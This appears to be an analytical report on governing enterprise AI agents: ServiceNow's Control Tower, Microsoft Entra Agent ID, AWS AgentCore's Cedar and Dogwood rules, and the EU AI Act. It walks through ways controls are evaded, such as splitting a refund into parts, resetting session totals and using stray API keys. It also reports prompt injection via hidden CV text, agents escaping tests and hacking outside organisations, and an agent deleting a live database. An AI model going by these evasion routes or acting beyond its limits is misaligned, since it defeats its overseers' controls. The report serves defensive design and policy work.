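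Products rarely fit a single plane. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate coordinates agents, and its next generation is also supposed to supervise them, including agents built with other developers' tools. *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (Dunlap, 2026) describes how Salesforce combines the same two jobs in MuleSoft Agent Fabric. MuleSoft also offers rogue-agent detection and a kill switch. Both require a company to first register each agent and link it to the software that relays its requests to a model, so unregistered agents are a problem for Salesforce's customers too. ServiceNow sells products for all three planes.

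### Agents the register misses

ServiceNow's product page, *Super Intelligence Control Tower*, promises an automatic inventory with "no blind spots". But connectors to a company's cloud services would not reveal an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop with a personal account. To find such agents, ServiceNow offers detection of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval, and uses Armis to find AI by watching network traffic. This should catch some of them, but it is unlikely to catch one that never touches the company's network.

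Agents on company systems can also escape notice. Techzine found that Control Tower can monitor agents very effectively on the big cloud providers' agent platforms, which produce detailed records in a common format. It cannot monitor an agent in an ordinary software container without extra work. Agents in business software such as SAP and Workday are even harder to monitor, because the makers of that software sell their own agents and have little reason to open their platforms to a competitor.

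In April 2026, a customer considering the product asked on ServiceNow's forum whether a policy would bind a Microsoft Copilot agent as it binds ServiceNow's own agents, or whether outside agents are effectively "read-only" (*How does AI Control Tower handle governance for third-party AI agents*, 2026). ServiceNow's documentation suggests that the answer differs by platform and by function, so a buyer has to check each combination it needs.

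Pitre concedes that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches, so ServiceNow also works with partners. On 28 October it formed an alliance with 11 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Okta but not Microsoft, Google or Salesforce. ServiceNow plans to certify the founding members' products to work with Control Tower. Frontier's *ServiceNow's AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026) advises buyers to treat certification as evidence to inspect and to run their own tests.

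A faulty connection can be worse than a missing one because nobody knows to compensate for it. In a setup guide, ServiceNow employee Snyder warns that missing components can make automated processes "fail silently". A broken connector could then look the same in the register as a platform with no agents.

A customer can estimate how many agents Control Tower misses by planting test agents. Suppose the retailer sets up ten harmless agents without registering them, and Control Tower finds eight. If the register lists 400 real agents, the true number is probably nearer 500. Ten is too few for a precise estimate, and the planted agents must resemble those that staff create, including a few in places where the retailer has no connector.

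### Alerts nobody handles

Control Tower collects security tasks, approvals and recommendations in one "Activity Center" and lists the most urgent first. Stewards still have to handle them, and a register of thousands of agents can produce more tasks than they have time for.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a separate safeguard for ServiceNow's own agents, which responds when triggers (events that start an agent) fire too often. By default, it only sends warning emails. Customers can choose a stricter mode that disables a trigger on its third consecutive day over the limit. A trigger that starts exceeding the limit on Monday would therefore run until Wednesday in the stricter mode, and indefinitely in the default mode if nobody reads the emails.

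ServiceNow addresses this with more automation. Customers can let Control Tower shut down an agent without approval, and they can have other AI agents resolve routine governance issues, with or without supervision. Automatic shutdown makes sense for an agent that sets prices, where an error can lose a lot of money within minutes and a mistaken shutdown does little harm. It makes less sense for an agent that runs a hospital's appointments, because shutting it down by mistake could do more harm than many of the faults it might develop.

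### ServiceNow's own agents

ServiceNow also sells agents, and Control Tower scores their quality and estimates how much money they save. Customers may use the same dashboard to decide whether to keep these agents, and ServiceNow has a commercial interest in favourable scores. Customers can't tell from the dashboard whether the scores are biased.

There is also a technical problem when ServiceNow's agents and the software that supervises them run on the same platform, because a fault or a stolen administrator account could affect both. Forrester's separation is meant to avoid this kind of dependence. Control Tower does provide outside supervision for agents on Amazon's platform.

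ServiceNow's best answer is that AI Passport uses open specifications, so other companies' products can issue and verify its credentials. Control Tower also takes in security data from other suppliers. Customers could go further by sending the logs of ServiceNow's agents to a system ServiceNow doesn't run and having a separate team score a sample.

### Evidence that it works

ServiceNow's customers report impressive numbers, but these measure automation rather than governance. Rolls-Royce credits ServiceNow's AI with handling 38,000 support tickets in a year that would otherwise have gone to staff, and with cutting resolution times by 34%. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering 'life-changing' results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes a ServiceNow executive as saying that the AI also keeps 77% of employee requests at Standard Chartered from reaching staff. A company could achieve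 these results with badly governed agents. HDFC Bank uses Control Tower for governance, and its chief information officer praises the visibility it provides but gives no figures.

Analysts have viewed ServiceNow's market position favourably. Charles Betz of Forrester told TechTarget that the contest among AI control towers is "ServiceNow's to lose", mainly because of its long experience with the CMDB. Techzine also thought ServiceNow was ahead of its competitors, but doubted that it could yet deliver the control it advertised.

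ServiceNow's announcements and the coverage by Techzine, TechTarget and Frontier give no measured results for governance, such as the share of agents found, the number of false alarms or the time from alert to shutdown. The case for Control Tower therefore rests on ServiceNow's claims and demonstrations. A buyer could measure shutdown time fairly easily by running a harmless test agent on each platform it uses, pressing the kill switch and checking the platform's own log for the agent's final tool call.

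## Microsoft Agent 365 and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: agent identities and checks on tool calls

Control Tower can block an action in advance by removing a permission or stopping traffic at a gateway. Microsoft and Amazon sell products built around these two controls. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity and controls which systems it can sign in to. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's policy feature checks each tool call against written rules, which can cover details such as the amount of a payment.

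A furniture retailer with an agent that issues refunds could use both. Entra could keep the agent out of the payroll system, while AgentCore could stop it from refunding $5,000 when its limit is $500.

### How an agent gets an identity

Employees at many companies use Entra ID to sign in to email, files and other systems. It issues access tokens, which are temporary passes to one system each. Entra Agent ID does the same for agents. Agent 365 is the control plane Microsoft sells around Entra Agent ID, with a register of agents, monitoring and network controls. Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365 generally available on 1 May for $15 per user per month, or as part of its Microsoft 365 E7 package. The licence covers people who manage, sponsor or use agents, so the price depends on the number of people, not agents.

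An agent identity has no password or key of its own. Microsoft keeps the credentials in a "blueprint", a template for one kind of agent. For the retailer, the process would look like this:

1. An administrator adds a blueprint for refund agents.
2. Software uses the blueprint to create one identity for the agent in the British shop and another for the agent in the German shop. Each has a permanent ID.
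3. When the British agent needs the refund system, the software running it presents the blueprint's credential and asks Entra for a token for that agent.
4. Entra applies the retailer's access rules and either issues the token or refuses.
5. The agent presents the token to the refund system, which checks it before accepting the request.

Blueprints let an administrator restrict or disable every refund agent at once, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to get tokens for all of its agents. According to Microsoft, agents can also automatically inherit permissions that an administrator grants through the blueprint. If only the British agent needs the warehouse records, the administrator should grant access to that agent alone.

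### The human sponsor

Whoever creates an agent identity has to name at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. Microsoft separates sponsors from owners, who handle settings and credentials. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and requests access on the agent's behalf. In a security incident, the sponsor may have to say whether the agent's behaviour was expected.

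If an employee creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. The agent then has a sponsor on record, but that person may only have been trying out an idea. Microsoft is previewing policies that require sponsors to reconfirm their agents periodically. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes another preview policy, which warns owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy would not catch an agent that runs regularly but is no longer useful.

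Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on. Microsoft added this restriction to its instructions in September, according to EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The restriction makes sense because a worried sponsor can act immediately, but only an owner or administrator, who can check what went wrong, can restart the agent.

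A sponsor also needs to know when to act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, access to relevant information, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Entra gives the sponsor the power to disable the agent. The retailer has to supply the rest, for example by sending the sponsor a weekly list of refunds and saying which patterns justify stopping the agent.

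### Acting for a user or in its own name

Suppose Maya, who works in customer service, asks the agent to refund an order. If the agent acts for her, Entra issues a token that names Maya as the user and the agent as the actor. The agent can use only those of her permissions that the company has delegated to it, as IMDA recommends.

When the agent processes returns overnight, no user is signed in, so it acts in its own name with its own permissions. This is convenient, but it means Maya's permissions no longer limit what the agent can do. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds might get the agent to issue one, and the refund system would record a legitimate request from the agent.

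Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes a third arrangement, in which an agent has its own user account, with a mailbox and calendar. Conditional Access is Entra's system of rules for deciding when to issue a token, and an agent's arrangement determines which rules apply.

| | For a signed-in user | In its own name | Through its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Maya asks for a refund | The agent processes returns overnight | The agent answers a team mailbox |
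| Whom the access rule must name | Maya or her group | The agent or its blueprint | All agents acting as users |
| What the rule can do | Block access, limit it or require another check, such as a second sign-in step | Block access | Block access |

A rule that administrators write for one arrangement in the table may not cover the others. A rule that blocks refund agents from the payroll system has no effect when the agent acts for Maya, because the token belongs to her. Microsoft points out that a rule for "all users" does not cover agents' own user accounts. A retailer that uses all three arrangements therefore needs three sets of rules, and should test each set by having an agent request something it should be denied.

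Investigators have a similar problem because the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, don't identify agents. An agent appears as an application when it uses its own identity and as a user when it uses its user account. Microsoft tells investigators to match these entries with Entra's sign-in logs, which do identify agents.

### What happens when someone disables an agent

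Disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, but keeps its record for investigators. As with Okta's kill switch, a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires.

Disabling a blueprint stops all of its agents from authenticating. This is useful if the fault is in their shared design, but if only one agent has gone wrong, it stops the working ones too. A software supplier can also publish one blueprint to many customers. If the supplier disables it everywhere, those customers' agents can fail.

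Some agents may keep running after an administrator disables agent identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that Microsoft products that expect an agent identity may fail, or may fall back to an ordinary application identity without the tracking and controls designed for agents. Agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, may never have had an agent identity. Microsoft began moving them to agent identities automatically in September 2026. An administrator should therefore check the refund system for new activity after disabling the agent.

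In a wider emergency, administrators can block all agents in the organisation with Conditional Access. This takes three policies: one for agents acting in their own name, one for agents' user accounts and one for people signing in to agents. Microsoft recommends running them in report-only mode first to see what they would stop. Doing this during an attack would delay the block, so a company should write and test the policies beforehand.

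### Agents on other companies' platforms

In July, Dunlap described Microsoft's governance as built into its own platforms rather than a separate layer above everyone's agents. But on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would extend Entra identities to agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft expects to finish rolling it out in December.

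Microsoft also says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. This shows wide adoption, but not how many of those agents have suitable permissions or an attentive sponsor. Microsoft can also do more with connected agents on some platforms than on others. An identity lets a company revoke the access that depends on Entra, but an Amazon agent may also hold Amazon credentials, which the company would have to revoke separately.

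### How AgentCore checks a tool call

AgentCore is a set of services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 in 13 of Amazon's cloud regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The feature works with a gateway that sits between agents and their tools:

1. The agent produces a tool call, such as a request to refund $120 for order 7731.
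2. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool.
3. A policy engine compares the call with the company's rules. It considers who is asking, which tool and gateway are involved, and the inputs, such as the amount.
4. If any "forbid" rule matches, the engine denies the call. If none does and at least one "permit" rule matches, it allows the call. If no rule matches, it denies the call.
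5. The gateway forwards or refuses the call, and AgentCore logs the decision.

The model has no part in steps 2 to 5, which makes this a deterministic control.

Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. The rule below adapts an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with the gateway's address shortened and amounts in whole dollars.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
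  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

This rule lets the refund agent issue a refund of up to $500. It also excludes negative amounts, which would otherwise fall below the limit and could distort a running total. If the agent acted for Maya, the retailer could put her username in the rule and give her a different limit from her manager's.

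Small errors are easy to make in such rules. In AWS's version, the text allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code only allows amounts less than 500, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500. AWS also lets people describe a rule in English and have software translate it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks can't establish whether the company meant "up to" or "under", so someone should test the rule with amounts of $499, $500 and $501.

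### Three refund requests

The first request is for a $120 refund for a damaged lamp. The engine allows it because the agent is the right one, the amount is below $500 and no other rule forbids the refund.

The second is for $1,800, for a sofa. No "permit" rule matches, so the engine denies it.

In the third, the agent tries to refund the same $1,800 in four parts of $450. It may do this because an attacker told it to, or because it is still trying to help the customer after the refusal. The engine allows all four, and the retailer pays out the full amount it had just refused.

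The rule worked as written. Cedar evaluates each request on its own and always gives the same request the same answer. This makes its decisions predictable and easy to audit, but it also means that no Cedar rule can refer to the sum of several refunds.

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. AgentCore supports it in 16 regions. In simplified form, the retailer's second rule would be:

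```
forbid process_refund when
  the total requested for this order,
  in this session and the last 24 hours,
  including this request, is above 500
```

A "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule, so a refund must now satisfy both.

| Request | First rule alone | Total for the order | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 for the lamp | Allow | $120 | Allow |
| $1,800 for the sofa | Deny | $1,800 | Deny |
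| First $450 for the sofa | Allow | $450 | Allow |
| Second $450 | Allow | $900 | Deny |
| Third $450 | Allow | $900 | Deny |
| Fourth $450 | Allow | $900 | Deny |

The total stays at $900 because the engine records a denied request as an error and does not add it to later sums. The second rule cuts the loss from $1,800 to $450. It can't prevent the first payment, which looks like any other refund.

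### Getting the total right

A cumulative rule in Dogwood can add up either requests or successful responses. This choice determines whether the rule can stop simultaneous payments, which were also a problem for the insurer's daily limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example, in which a rule that adds up responses lets three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 past a $5,000 cap, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

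Counting requests is safer for payments, but it can lead the engine to deny legitimate refunds. If the refund tool crashes after the engine approves a $450 refund, the customer may get nothing, but the $450 still counts toward the limit. A second attempt by the agent would bring the total to $900, and the engine would deny it. The retailer needs someone who can resolve such cases.

The retailer also needs a way to pay legitimate large refunds. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. The retailer could likewise permit an $1,800 refund after a supervisor approves that order and amount. This enforces a human checkpoint, provided the agent can't give the approval itself. If the rule required two approvals, the same person could give both, because AgentCore's count does not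 distinguish between callers.

The most serious weakness is that each total covers only one session. The software calling the gateway supplies the session's ID, and a new ID restarts the total from zero. If the retailer's software opens a session for each chat, a customer could get $450 in each of four chats. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a similar limit on the number of calls as "not a security control against a determined caller". Changing a Dogwood rule also ends the sessions in progress, and the new ones start with no history.

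A rule can also look back no more than 24 hours, so a patient attacker could take $450 a day. The obvious remedy is for the refund system to keep a permanent total of refunds for each order and refuse to pay back more than the customer paid. If the retailer can't change that system, it could add its own code at the gateway. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes code that runs before or after each tool call. Such code could look up earlier refunds in a database, but developers would have to test and protect it as carefully as the rules.

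AWS also introduced limits on how much each user can consume across all the tools, models and agents behind a gateway. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, the limits cover requests, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and open connections, by the second or minute. They can contain an agent that repeats a failed call all night, but four refunds in an afternoon, however large, would probably not trigger them.

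Cumulative rules are worth having for an agent that pays out money, but they have drawbacks. Cedar's tools for formally analysing a set of rules do not work on Dogwood's history-based conditions. The engine must also store what agents did, which for a refund agent could include customers' names and complaints. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the records that make an agent accountable can threaten privacy.

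### Sequences that are not about money

Dogwood can also address the leak that Kaptein and colleagues describe, using a rule that could forbid the agent from sending outside email for a set time after it reads a confidential database. This rule is cruder than the probability estimates they propose, since it would also block emails that contain nothing confidential, but it needs no calibration.

The rule can cover several agents if the session carries over from one to the next. AgentCore passes the session along automatically within one Amazon account and region. If the request goes through other software, the deployer has to add code to forward the session. AgentCore's history-based rules do not work across accounts or regions, so a company that keeps its advisory and trading agents in separate accounts could not use such a rule to enforce the barrier between them.

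### What still gets through

An agent may be able to reach the refund system without going through AgentCore's gateway. If a developer left an API key (a fixed password for software) in the agent's files, the agent might use it to call the payment company directly, and Conditional Access does not apply to API keys. The retailer should revoke such keys and have the payment system accept refund requests only through the gateway. Agent 365 can also restrict some agents, including those built in Copilot Studio and those running on employees' computers, to approved web addresses.

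**Broad permissions** are harder to notice because everything appears to work. The security firm Compass Security (2026) tried to give an Entra agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that the firm considers dangerous. This shows that Entra's built-in restrictions largely leave it to customers to limit agents to the permissions they need. The count is not a direct measure of risk, since many of the 944 may be harmless and some companies need the powerful ones. Microsoft may also have changed the restrictions since Compass Security published the results in June.

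AgentCore has a safer default because it denies everything that no rule permits. A hurried developer can undo this with one rule that permits every tool. Cedar's analysis may flag that rule, but someone still has to decide which tools the agent needs.

Neither product can check whether a permitted action is justified. Suppose a customer requests a refund by falsely claiming that a $450 table arrived broken. The agent has a valid identity, the order exists and the amount is within both limits. Entra's monitoring looks for signs such as unfamiliar systems and sudden increases in sign-ins, and an ordinary refund produces neither. AgentCore can require the agent to look up the order first, which would stop it from inventing one but wouldn't show whether the table was damaged.

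If the false claim comes with hidden instructions to the agent, AgentCore can also get a score between 0 and 1 from Guardrails, Amazon's content-screening service, and deny the call if the score passes a threshold. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the cloud consultancy Classmethod explains the setup and tries it out, but doesn't measure how many attacks the scores catch. The threshold is a fixed rule, but the score is a judgement that can be wrong, so a strict threshold will block some honest customers and a loose one will miss some attacks.

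The retailer can sometimes turn the reason into a fact that software can check. For example, it could permit a refund for returned furniture only after the warehouse system confirms the return. If the customer keeps a table, the warehouse has no return to confirm, so an employee would have to look at the photographs.

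## The European Union: a general AI law applied to agents

Unlike Singapore's voluntary guidance for agents, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It has no separate category for agents, which were not in common use when the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and AI whose output people use there. Its strictest rules do not apply until December 2027.

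### How the Act reaches agents

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and works out from its input how to produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are together enough to cover agents. The Commission describes its views as preliminary.

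Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). A tool call that deletes a record is not obviously a prediction or a recommendation, but the definition lists these only as examples. It also mentions outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", which describes a tool call well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that most agents count as AI systems.

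The Act divides duties among the developer of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer.

### Which rules apply to which agent

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for one of the listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Other systems may be subject only to transparency duties, or to none.

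| What the agent does | Main rules for the system | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk (listed use) | 2 December 2027 |
| Acts as a safety component in a surgical robot | High-risk (regulated product) | 2 August 2028 |
| Answers customers' questions about orders | Transparency: customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Reorders stock for a warehouse | None of these | – |

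High-risk agents must also follow the transparency rules if they deal with people directly. The Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, apply to every agent.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the delay largely to late technical standards. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that since 2 December 2026 the rules on marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video have also applied to older systems.

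Separate rules cover the general-purpose model inside an agent. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. A model's autonomy and use of tools are among the factors that can place it in this group. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and developers who follow it are expected to test models with tools and over sequences of actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not.

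The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, so being able to take many kinds of action does not by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it can only read files. The Replit agent that deleted a live database probably would not be high-risk, because general coding is not a listed use. It would rank as a more serious risk under IMDA's factors, which include write access and reversibility.

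Purpose can also be hard to determine. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

### A recruitment agent

A Spanish hotel chain, for example, might receive 2,000 applications for 40 summer jobs and buy an agent that screens and ranks the applicants, invites the top 120 to interviews and emails rejections to the other 1,880. The supplier, which built the agent on another company's model, would be the provider, and the hotel chain would be the deployer.

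An agent that ranks or shortlists job applicants is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, puts such tools in that class even if recruiters can override them. Software that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

The supplier might try to use this exemption by splitting the product into one agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that sends emails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent this by treating agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Having a recruiter approve every rejection would not help either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, as this one does when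 it scores applicants.

The chain's managers might instead give the CVs to a general-purpose assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the draft guidelines, such an assistant counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. If the provider has ruled them out and the chain still uses the assistant to rank CVs, the chain may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have duties designed for a software company, and the original provider might not have to help.

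### What the high-risk duties would require

From December 2027, the supplier will have to manage the agent's risks throughout its life under Article 9. The article covers foreseeable misuse, such as an applicant hiding text in a CV that tells the agent to rank that CV first, though it does not mention least privilege. The supplier could test for this misuse and separate the part of the agent that reads CVs from the tool that sends emails.

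Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which many tasks given to agents lack. There is no single correct ranking of 2,000 applicants, for example, but the supplier can check whether the agent misreads qualifications or scores similar applicants differently.

The system must also record events automatically (Article 12), and the deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Useful logs would show each score, the model version, any change a recruiter made and every email sent. An applicant may complain after the six months, so the chain may have reason to keep some records longer, but data protection law requires it to justify doing so.

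Article 14 covers **human oversight**. The supplier must design the agent so that people can understand its limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not require a human checkpoint before every action. The supplier must build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

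This agent should hold its rejection emails until a recruiter releases them. Reading all 1,880 applications at one a minute would take about 31 hours. Reading a random sample of 200 would take less than three and a half hours. If 5% of the rejections were mistakes, the sample would contain about ten of them, though the recruiter might not notice them because people often miss agents' errors.

Under Article 26, the hotel chain must follow the supplier's instructions, give oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the agent and suspend it if a serious risk appears. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that none of this clearly obliges a deployer to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. The gap may be smaller than they suggest if the instructions are precise, such as "release no rejection without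 review". An instruction to "maintain appropriate oversight" would allow the chain to do very little.

### Reporting a serious incident

If the chain discovers that the agent has been marking down older applicants, it may have to treat this as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, as well as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The chain would have to tell the supplier immediately, and then the authority that supervises such products.

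Article 73 requires the supplier to report an incident once it establishes a link between the agent and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the supplier or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and the most serious disruption.

The 15 days start only once somebody notices, and rejected applicants are unlikely to discover a pattern because they see only their own result. The chain could check for one by comparing rejection rates between groups after each hiring round, though it would have to handle the personal data lawfully.

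The cause may also be hard to find. The bias could come from the model, the supplier's instructions or the chain's past hiring records, and each company may hold only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that system providers must investigate incidents, but the Act does not specifically require them to report the results.

Accountability under the Act is mainly to regulators. A rejected applicant can complain to the supervising authority but cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself. To sue, the applicant would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law.

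### Where stopping and reversing become hard

*Regulating AI Agents* accepts that the Act covers agents but argues that it suits them badly. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the assumption that a product's risks are stable and that its maker can assess them before selling it. An agent's risks can change after the sale, for example when the deployer gives it another tool.

An automatic stop works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it. The hotel chain could have the agent stopped automatically if it tries to send more than 100 rejections an hour, but that limit would not catch an agent that penalises applicants for gaps in employment. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. The chain can restore an earlier ranking, but by then some of the rejected applicants may have taken other jobs.

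Responsibility is also spread across many companies. If the agent uses an outside service to check references, the maker of that service may be neither a model developer nor a system provider under the Act. The agent's supplier then has to rely largely on a contract to get information and cooperation from that maker. The supplier may also know too little about the underlying model to explain the model's failures to the other companies in the chain.

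Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that policymakers:

- regulate the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do, as well as the models and systems themselves;
- consider how contract law, tort law and financial regulation could help;
- bring information that the Act already requires together in one body, such as the EU's AI Office;
- replace some one-off reporting with continuing visibility into how agents behave;
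- give regulators more expertise, staff and technical infrastructure.

These are directions for reform rather than finished rules, and the paper leaves contract, tort and financial law for later work. The first recommendation is the most useful because it would bring the Act closer to what a deployer can control.

### The case for broad duties

A law written specifically for agents would have to define them, and there is no agreed definition. A company could redesign or relabel a product to escape the law. Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and MCP did not exist until after the Act came into force.

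Regulators can adapt broad duties through interpretation. The draft guidelines on linked agents closed a possible loophole without changing the Act. At a meeting in November, the AI Office raised agents as a possible subject for further advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, show how Article 14 might be adapted to agents. They agree that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards may be too late. They propose that people set rules, values and conditions for escalation before each run, then inspect the results and improve the rules for the next one. They consider this "arguably in line with" Article 14.

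The hotel chain could bar its agent from searching applicants' social media and require it to pass every application with an employment gap to a recruiter. After each hiring round, recruiters would inspect a sample and revise these rules. This answers much of the objection that people cannot supervise an agent in real time. But the proposal is philosophical, and no trial has shown that it works. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it could create an illusion of control.

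It also doesn't solve the problems of missing information or toolmakers outside the Act. Broad duties supported by detailed guidance for agents would probably work better than a separate law, because the Commission can revise guidance more easily. Without that guidance, the hotel chain has to guess what "appropriate and proportionate" oversight means.

### Agents that escape during testing

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that its powers include asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports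 that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches such incidents. It is largely product law, built around "placing on the market", and a model in testing may never reach the market. The Commission argues that developers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. If the Commission is wrong, a company could have fewer duties for an unreleased model than for a safer one on sale. The question matters in practice because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal used a model meant only for internal use.

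Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that recalling a model may achieve little if the developer switches to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as restricting internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Restricting access would be a deterministic control and would address the cause of several recent incidents more directly than a recall.

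Enforcement will also need specialists. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, will be hiring from the same small pool of specialists.

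### Data protection law already applies

The hotel chain faces binding rules before 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies because the agent processes applicants' personal data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but they require safeguards.

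An automatic rejection could well fall under this rule, and might still do so if a recruiter approves it without reading it. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, deals specifically with agents. According to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the guidance requires an organisation to design and document its data flows. It also calls for a specific analysis of who is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and who is a processor, which acts for the controller. The hotel chain would normally be the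 controller and the supplier a processor, but a reference-checking service might also be a controller.

Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) points out that an organisation that adds an agent to an existing process will often have to reassess its compliance. A recruiter may forget most of a CV, but an agent might store it in memory, send it to an outside model and search for more information about the applicant. The employer can limit this by withholding web search and deleting the agent's memory after each hiring round. Such limits protect both privacy and security. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* notes the AEPD's view that a well-designed agent can strengthen compliance.

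The AI recommendations that France's regulator, the CNIL, issued up to July 2025 focus on developing AI systems, so they are more useful to the companies that build the agent and its model than to the hotel chain.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published an analysis of agents before the Spanish guidance, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes. The two regulators have similar concerns, but Britain has left the EU and applies its own version of the GDPR. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions on wider grounds, unless they involve especially sensitive data. People must still be able to learn about a decision, challenge it and get human intervention.

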